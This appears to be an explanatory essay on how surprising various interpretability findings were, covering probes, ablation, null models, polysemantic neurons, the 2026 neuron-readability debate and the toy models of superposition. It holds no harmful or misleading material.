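# Which interpretability findings were surprising and which were expected

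## What it means for a finding to be surprising

Interpretability researchers study trained neural networks to work out what the very large collection of numbers inside them does. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns these numbers, but nobody writes the resulting program. Researchers have reported maps of the world inside language models and single units that respond to French text, and for many such findings they stated or implied that the result was surprising. Readers tend to take surprise as a sign that the field has learned something.

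Researchers often disagree about whether a result was surprising, partly because two groups came to study language models in parallel. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes their histories. One group began in natural language processing (NLP), which develops software for human language, and was publishing analyses of how networks handle grammar by 2016. The other began in computer vision, where Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. This group turned to language models a year later. Many of its members came from outside NLP, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums that NLP researchers did not read.

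When mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, some NLP researchers called particular results "not new". Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again", probing being a standard way to read information out of a network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into model behavior. Both sides could be right about the same paper, since it could use an established method to discover something previously unknown.

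### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. It takes a list of numbers that encodes a text or an image and returns another list, such as a probability for each possible next word. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples.

The computation runs in stages called layers, and a typical layer contains many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, a single number, is the neuron's activation. It depends on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

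A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which we can picture as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*), and a fixed pattern across many neurons is a direction in it. A "feature" is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction that involves hundreds of neurons.

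Definitions of a feature vary. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka count any interpretable property encoded in neurons, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that a feature's activation causally affect what the model does. Finding a feature is less surprising under the first definition because it has fewer requirements.

The language models that researchers study most are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer makes two additions to that list. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a block of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's list separately. In outline:

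new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), this running list is called the residual stream because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. After any number of layers, the stream equals the original input list plus everything the layers have added. This picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

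Because of that sum, any information the input list contained about a word may still be readable many layers later, unless some layer cancels or obscures it. Finding information deep inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network computed it there.

### Three ways of looking inside

The simplest method is to run many texts or images through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate a chosen neuron or direction, and look for what the top-ranked ones have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews several weaknesses of this method. The person interpreting the list may see a human concept where the network uses a different one. In a 2021 experiment on BERT, a language model from Google, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even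 arbitrarily chosen directions often produce lists with a plausible theme.

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To test whether a layer carries information about parts of speech, the researcher labels the words in a set of sentences, records the layer's activations, trains the probe on some of the sentences and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe's accuracy can be surprising, but a probe can't reveal a concept nobody had thought of, because the researcher has to choose the property in advance.

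Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part. The researcher sets the part's activation to zero, or replaces it with another value, and observes how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If copying one part's activations moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that part carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

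Ablation can mislead because overwriting activations may push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. It can also mislead when a network has backup routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two nodes each copy the input, and the output is on whenever either node is on. Removing either node alone changes nothing, although each is sufficient to produce the behaviour. So if a researcher expects a part to matter and removing it has no effect, the expectation may still be right.

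### Surprise and evidence

Information theory has a measure of surprise that fits these cases. If someone gave a result probability *p* before it was known (their prior), its surprise for them is −log₂ *p* bits. Each halving of the prior adds one bit. A result with a prior of 90% carries 0.15 bits of surprise, one with a prior of 50% carries one bit, and one with a prior of 10% carries 3.3 bits.

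The number of bits depends on how specifically one describes the result. A person might have given "Some neuron in this model responds mainly to French" a prior of 60%, which makes 0.7 bits, and "Neuron 841 in the third layer responds mainly to French" a prior of one in a thousand, which makes ten bits. Few people would call the second statement the greater discovery. Surprise in bits measures how improbable a person thought an outcome was, and an outcome can be improbable just because it is described in detail.

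To measure what a result teaches, one needs rival hypotheses. Suppose the rivals are "networks contain clean structure" and "networks are a mess", a contrast that one speaker draws in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Suppose also that a study looks for a tidy mechanism and finds one, and that this result had probability 0.9 if networks contain clean structure and 0.3 if they are a mess. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

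odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Someone who began at even odds ends at 3 to 1 in favour of clean structure, a move from 50% to 75%. That person had given the result a probability of 0.6, the average of 0.9 if the structure is clean and 0.3 if it is not, so it carried only 0.7 bits of surprise. A failure to find the mechanism would have had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 in those two cases. It would have carried 1.3 bits of surprise and changed the person's belief more, from 50% to about 13%, or odds of 1 to 7.

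A result that had probability 0.01 under both hypotheses carries 6.6 bits of surprisal, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't change the odds between them. A strange detail of one model can likewise be unexpected without favoring any of the views people hold.

Two people can agree on how strongly a result supports a hypothesis and still differ in how surprising they find it, because they started with different beliefs. Suppose a result has probability 0.95 if networks contain clean structure and 0.05 if they don't, a likelihood ratio of 19. For a believer who starts out 95% confident in clean structure, the result carries about 0.14 bits of surprise. For a sceptic who starts at 5%, it carries about 3.4 bits and raises their confidence to 50%.

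### Finding out what people expected

The probabilities in those examples are invented, and published findings rarely come with real ones. Evidence about what to expect comes from forecasts recorded in advance, previously published theory or data, and null models.

A recorded forecast is the most direct evidence of whether a finding was surprising. It shows what a named person thought on a given date, which protects it from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they run it. But a preregistered plan need not state what the researchers expect to find, so it can't replace a forecast. Forecasts cover only the questions someone thought to ask, so they miss findings nobody had imagined. A forecaster may also give a result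 a 10% chance mainly because they don't know the literature.

Earlier publications can show that an idea was available, but not how many people had read it or how likely those people thought it was. Hindsight also biases this evidence, because a large literature contains contradictory predictions, and once the result is known it is easy to find the one that came true.

Earlier publications are most useful for separating the new parts of a finding from the old. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. NLP researchers had by then characterised individual attention heads with predictable behaviour. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the advance was interpreting how pairs of heads interact, which did excite NLP researchers. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations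 into many candidate features, build directly on decades of work in sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out. That history makes the method unsurprising, but it leaves open how much one should have expected the method to find in a large language model.

A null model is a comparison case without the claimed structure. The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to an accidental one. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The analysis had run many tests without correcting for their number. Interpretability researchers can build null models with little effort, for example by keeping a network's design, replacing its weights with random numbers, and repeating the analysis.

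The test itself is simple. One builds *B* random networks and counts how many of them score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value, which is small when random networks seldom do as well, is:

p = (count + 1) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test on BERT with 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers, and by much less than they beat always guessing the most common class. The other layers can still contain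 information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the input list for each word and survives a pass through random layers.

Random weights are one of several possible null models, and each tests something different. Keeping the trained input lists and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have done as well by fitting noise, and a half-trained copy of the network helps show when the structure appears during training. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem as probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings sparse autoencoders received similar interpretability scores on trained and random networks.

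Null models help estimate the likelihood ratio more than they help measure surprise. They estimate how probable a result is when the claimed structure is absent, which is the ratio's denominator. In the sentiment experiment that probability was high, so the probe's accuracy, however impressive it looked, was weak evidence that training had built a representation of sentiment. A null model cannot show what anyone believed beforehand. Many early probing studies lacked proper baselines, so their readers could reasonably have been astonished by an accuracy that a random network would have matched.

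Whether a finding is surprising depends on what its audience already expected, and computer vision and NLP researchers expected different things. In 2020, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant highlighting the pixels that had influenced a classification. Olah's programme of tracing how neurons connect was new there, and Saphra and Wiegreffe call it crucial to that field. When the programme moved to language models, it was largely not new to NLP researchers, because its goals and methods continued work they had been doing for years.

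Anyone who calls a finding surprising should say whom it surprised. That might be the team that ran the study, a forecaster who recorded a prediction before the result, specialists in a neighbouring field, or an imaginary reader who knew everything in print. If a finding would not have surprised that imaginary reader, this shows only that the pieces were available, and someone still had to put them together.

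## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of the image classifier InceptionV1. It described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. They later reported polysemantic neurons in language models, and much of the field gave up on interpreting networks one neuron at a time. In 2026 several teams, including Cammarata's, went back to studying single neurons and found most of them interpretable.

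### One concept per neuron, or many

Before 2020, people held two ideas about what a single neuron does. The simpler one was that each neuron represents one concept. Neuroscientists joke about a "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's grandmother, and AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses the name for an artificial neuron that responds to only one thing. The idea had some support from research on real brains. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) mentions the well-known cells that respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

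Artificial networks seemed to work this way too. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a neuron that responded to cat faces. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a single unit that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the early studies that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. But a researcher who starts with a concept and searches for the neuron that tracks it best can succeed even if nearly all the other neurons are unreadable.

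The other idea is that each concept is spread over many neurons. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described "distributed representations", in which a concept is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Paul Smolensky made a similar argument that year, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the point that concepts need not line up with individual neurons. Using patterns increases capacity. Ten on/off units can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 patterns.

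Neuroscientists also had evidence of mixing. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond to combinations of task conditions, such as a certain picture at a certain stage of a memory test. They called this "mixed selectivity" and argued that it is useful because a weighted sum of such cells' activity can distinguish more situations.

A small example shows how easily mixed neurons can arise. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to record how much cat (*c*) and how much car (*r*) an image contains. It could give each quantity its own neuron, or it could do this:

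neuron 1 = (*c* + *r*) / √2

neuron 2 = (*c* − *r*) / √2

Both neurons now respond to cats and to cars. The next layer can still recover both features. It gets *c*, for example, by adding the two activations and dividing by √2. The two neurons represent only two features, so this isn't *superposition*, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of arrangement as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

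There was also a reason to expect each neuron to respond to one kind of thing. A layer applies its fixed function to each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues explain that this distinguishes neurons from other directions in the space and makes them more likely to be individually meaningful. A well-read person in 2019 therefore had arguments on both sides and should not have been very confident either way.

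### The cat and car neuron

Tigges and colleagues trace the observation of polysemantic neurons back to a 2016 paper by Anh Nguyen and colleagues. Existing methods produced a single picture of what a neuron responded to, while Nguyen's team produced one for each type of image that activated it. Their example was a unit for the class "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of fruit and vegetables and to a shop front seen from the street. These images look very different, but they are clearly related because both show a grocery store.

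In *Zoom In*, Olah's team studied a neuron using feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting pictures showed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The reading that became standard, as AISafety.info describes it, is that two unrelated features ended up on the same neuron, which does not detect any underlying feature that cats and cars share.

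The neuron in *Zoom In* contradicted the expectation of one concept per neuron, at least for that network. Researchers in the distributed tradition had expected shared neurons for more than thirty years, but their view did not require the things sharing a neuron to be unrelated. For example, bulls, roosters and uncles would all activate a unit that stands for "male", a property they have in common. The things that activated the neuron in *Zoom In* appeared to share no such property.

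*Zoom In* also contained a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons, as though the network were storing the car there for later use. The essay used this circuit to introduce superposition. It was an important piece of evidence, but Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the only such circuit the team showed and the only one he ever saw. A single example proves that such circuits exist, but it is almost no evidence of how common they are.

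### Language models in 2023

Three 2023 studies looked at neurons in language models on a larger scale. In a project that Cammarata had started, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the team scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

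In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a rubric that ran up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The researchers concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and instead studied the candidate features that a sparse autoencoder finds.

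Gurnee and colleagues got more encouraging results by training probes that could use at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the probe had to find the single neuron that best predicted a property. They did this for more than 100 properties in seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many neurons responded to long lists of unrelated phrases, and the models seemed to identify a phrase such as "social security" by combining several of these neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text was Python code.

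These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the teams studied different neurons. Gurnee's team used probes to find the best neuron for a chosen property, as Le's team had done with cats, while the OpenAI and Anthropic teams looked at ordinary neurons. A model can have an excellent Python neuron even if nobody can make sense of its median neuron. Even for the good cases, Gurnee's team wrote that their methods could not support conclusive statements about monosemanticity, a neuron's having exactly one feature.

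By the end of 2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers had good reason to think that most neurons in language models were uninterpretable, though published papers had already reported exceptions.

### Going back to neurons

Part of the case against using neurons to interpret models turned out to rest on a poor comparison. An MLP block computes the activation of each neuron, then mixes these activations to produce its output. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier researchers who compared neurons with sparse autoencoders used the numbers in that output in place of the neuron activations. Each of those numbers is a sum over thousands of neurons, so there was little reason to expect it to be interpretable.

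Arora's team, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, used the activations before the mixing step. Their task was subject-verb agreement: after "The athlete that the managers", Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "like" and not "likes". The team recorded how strongly the model preferred the correct verb, ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, and kept only the top-ranked ones. They set every other neuron to its average activation over the dataset. The score for such a circuit is its faithfulness:

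faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

"Circuit" is the strength of the preference with only the circuit left intact, and "nothing" is its strength with all the neurons averaged. If the preference for the right verb is 4 points in the full model, 0 with all the neurons averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact. If the circuit is complete, this should remove almost all of the preference.

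Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with sparse autoencoders. Circuits with roughly 200 of the model's around 459,000 MLP neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. For two-step questions, such as naming the capital of a given city's state, the team found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the answer by steering them.

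This is strong evidence that a few neurons can matter a great deal, but its scope is narrow. The 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural in sentences built from templates. The averaged neurons still supplied whatever those sentences had in common, including that a verb should come next, and the rest of the network was still needed to produce a sentence. Even a small circuit could consist entirely of neurons that nobody can describe.

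Cammarata's October 2026 essay made the broader claim that neurons are readable. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was revising his own earlier conclusions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

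A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In older models a neuron was mostly either off or positive, but in models like Qwen3 the activation is the product of two numbers and can also be strongly negative. A neuron might therefore respond to one thing when positive and another when negative. Counting poles separately makes sense because the two signs push the model in opposite directions, but it also makes a high score easier to reach, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles.

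According to Cammarata, many of the apparent exceptions come from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then began responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its triggers unrelated. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation and credits the idea to a little-noticed passage in a 2021 paper he co-wrote.

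Cammarata also reinterpreted the evidence from 2020. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to a report in *MIT Technology Review* relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). He found nothing later in the network that recovers the car information supposedly hidden in the dog neurons' circuit. He attributes the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 to ordinary design problems. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

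The retraining result is the most persuasive of these because changing one thing had a large effect. The V-shape explanation is weaker. As Sharkey and colleagues pointed out, people readily find themes even in lists of examples for arbitrary directions, and a shape that fits both cats and cars could be another such theme. But the explanation is easy to test, because if it is right, plain V shapes with no cat or car in the picture should also activate the neuron.

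Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire and including Cammarata, followed in November with a technical paper on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team kept only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

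They then grouped each neuron's activations by what had caused them and how later neurons used the output. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. The paper still calls some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. A model that had read a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because random text seldom shares even the general topic. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any replacement could have repaired, though only where the neuron fired strongly. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions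 had only picked up a coincidence.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Many of these disagreements come from two different ways to ask what a neuron is for. One can collect the inputs that make it fire, or one can look at what it contributes to the model when it does. An MLP neuron, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, makes a very simple contribution to the residual stream:

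contribution = activation × *w*

The activation changes with the input, but *w* is a list of numbers fixed during training. So a neuron can fire in very different situations, but what it adds varies only in size and sign.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a good example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

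Neurons in a language model will often seem to respond to unrelated things, because the model's task is to predict the next word and two passages can have nothing in common except what comes next. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to unrelated text. Many of these cases turned out to be places where the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

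Shone and Dunlap sampled cases of neurons firing and found that the neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, so such blends seem to be rare. The fixed form of *w* doesn't guarantee this, since *w* could itself be a blend. A neuron that stood for both cats and cars, for example, would add some of each to every picture of a car, and other neurons would have to cancel out the cat part.

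How much a neuron's responses to unrelated things matter depends on its use. They matter a great deal if an engineer wants to use the neuron to detect harmful text. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally did this better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, which means switching a neuron on to change the model's behaviour, only the neuron's effect on that behaviour matters, and neurons did about as well as trained methods.

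Researchers in this area disagree about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, identifies five criteria that they use. A unit may count as monosemantic if its inputs are coherent, if it reliably detects a concept, if a short description covers its behaviour, if it plays a single causal role, or if nobody can usefully split it further. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the John neuron has a single causal role but, to most readers, incoherent inputs.

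The 90% figure also depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the figure as precise. The *Titanic* neuron's weaker activations include other sea voyages and steam engines, and people will disagree about whether it responds to one thing or three. Because the main evidence concerns strong activations, the estimate is best read as a claim about what neurons do when they activate strongly.

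### The objections

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed reply. Tigges's sparsity result came from a single model, so the inneratom-ai group repeated the measurement on 23 open models. For each model, the group calculated how many neurons it must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3, though the group tested a narrower range of sizes in those families.

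Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have one main job. But the result weakens the hope that readable neurons make a readable network, because the explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow. Arora's figure is only 200 neurons largely because the task was narrower. Choosing between "like" and "likes" takes only a small part of the information a model uses to predict the next word, while holding the loss steady means preserving all of it.

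Two of inneratom-ai's checks bear on the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, the one that handles every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% with all the neurons ranked together. The group also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models came from the router. If a router sends an expert mostly medical words, every neuron in that expert will look like a medical neuron. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which word it is handling.

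In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong author, testingthewaters (2026), objected to the texts used, arguing that the point of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), or on patterns the model has to pick up from the prompt. This is a fair request for more experiments, and an important one for safety, but it gives no reason to think the neurons would fail.

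*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder for people to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the design changes that Cammarata credits with making neurons clean, so both results may well be right. If so, the readability of neurons depends partly on how engineers build networks.

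*Media Monitor* summarises remarks from several established researchers who doubted the essay as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford University said in October that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The technical paper came out after that, so the first criticism is weaker now. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

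Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Labeling a neuron as a detector of references to the *Titanic* doesn't explain how thousands of earlier neurons combine to produce that response, or how the model uses it along with everything else active at the time. Cammarata accepts part of this, and has said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

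### Which result was the bigger surprise

The 2026 essay caused more excitement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it, and *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who called it a "major moment in scientific history". These reactions show the mood of the audience, many of whom had heard for years that networks were black boxes.

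The original finding should have been only mildly surprising to a well-informed reader. In 1986 Hinton and Smolensky had given reasons to expect shared neurons, and in 2016 Nguyen's team had shown neurons that respond to several kinds of trigger. The new claim was that the triggers had nothing in common, and Cammarata has now taken that back for the most famous example. The 2023 audits mattered more because they examined typical neurons, and they did more to justify the field's move to sparse autoencoders.

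The revision was the bigger surprise, at least for people who had accepted those audits, because it contradicted a view that specialists held with some confidence and had built their methods around. Three teams, each using its own methods, have produced evidence for it. Transluce and Anthropic found single neurons useful in Llama 3.1 8B, and Goodfire found the same in Qwen models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, according to *Media Monitor*. This may be partly because he co-authored the 2023 paper that reported seemingly dedicated neurons in the middle layers.

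Still, the gap between 1.7% and 90% exaggerates how much anyone has learned about neurons. The first figure counts explanations that predicted activations well in GPT-2 XL. The second counts main jobs, by pole and mostly at strong activations, in a much newer model. Cammarata credits both better tools and better models for the difference, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL would do much to separate the two effects.

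## Storing more features than there are dimensions

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This was the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons until the neuron studies of 2026 called it into question. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks do this routinely because the world has far more properties worth tracking than any layer has neurons. If a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 5,000 features, the features can't each have their own neuron, and many neurons will respond to several things. But mixed neurons don't prove that a network is using superposition, because, as the cat and car arithmetic showed, neurons can be mixed even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

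Mathematicians had largely worked out whether such a code is possible before anyone asked whether trained networks use one.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *m*. A standard bound guarantees at least e^(*m*ε²/4) directions whose overlaps are all below ε. With ε = 0.1, the bound gives about 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 8,000. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a related result from 1984, shows that one can map points from a high-dimensional space into a much smaller one and nearly preserve the distances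 between them.

To read a feature, one measures how far the activations point in its direction. When directions overlap, this measurement also picks up a little of every other active feature, which researchers call interference. If the directions are random and *k* other features are active, the typical error in *m* dimensions is about √(*k*/*m*). In 4,000 dimensions, 40 active features give an error of 0.1, which is tolerable, but 4,000 give an error as large as the signal. A network could therefore store many features only if they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

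Compressed sensing, a field that grew rapidly in the mid-2000s, made this precise. It studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Recovering a list of *n* numbers with *k* non-zero entries takes roughly *k* log(*n*/*k*) measurements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that this rules out exponential growth in the case that matters for networks. If each feature is active with a fixed probability *p*, adding features also adds active features, so the number a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its dimensions. Leaving aside a constant factor, the limit is 1/(*p* ln(1/*p*)) features per dimension, or about 22 when each feature is active 1% of the time and 145 when it is active 0.1% of the time.

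There was also a precedent in language. Older NLP systems gave each word a single vector, whatever its meaning in context. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, the garment) + α₂ v(tie, the drawn match) + …

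They recovered the senses with sparse coding, which represents each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. About 2,000 entries were enough for the whole vocabulary, in a space of a few hundred dimensions. They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition". But those systems gave each word only one vector, so the senses of "tie" had to be mixed. The result shows that such sums can be separated again, and leaves open whether a network would create them when it didn't have to.

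By 2021, a well-read person could have been close to certain that storing more features than dimensions was possible, and might have thought it fairly likely that networks did this to some extent. Elhage and colleagues say the idea wasn't new, but as far as they knew, nobody had shown it unambiguously in a trained network before.

### The toy model

They built a network small enough to understand completely. Its input *x* is a list of *n* made-up features. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

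*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction the network assigns to one feature. *W*ᵀ*W* is a table of how much each direction overlaps with every other, scaled by their lengths. The bias *b* is a constant the network adds to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Because the researchers generated the data, they knew what the features were, which nobody knows for a real language model. They set each feature to zero with probability *S* and otherwise drew a value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by an importance *I* for each feature:

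*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

In one experiment, the network had to store 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU, trained as a baseline, kept the five most important features, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, no matter how sparse the data was. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As features were active less often, it stored more than five, starting with the less important ones.

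The ReLU makes such a difference because it removes some interference. If one feature is active and an inactive feature has a negative overlap with it, the inactive feature's output falls below zero and the ReLU clips it to zero, which is the correct value. A negative bias lets the ReLU do the same for small positive overlaps. The linear version can't remove interference in either way, so any overlap adds error.

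### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important and sufficiently sparse features and two dimensions, the trained network arranges the features as a regular pentagon. The features, labelled A to E in order around a circle, are 72° apart. If every direction has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and features two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. The table uses a bias of −0.31 throughout and gives the sum before the bias and the final output, first when only A is active, at strength 1, and then when A and C both are.

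| Feature | A active: sum | A active: output | A and C active: sum | A and C active: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

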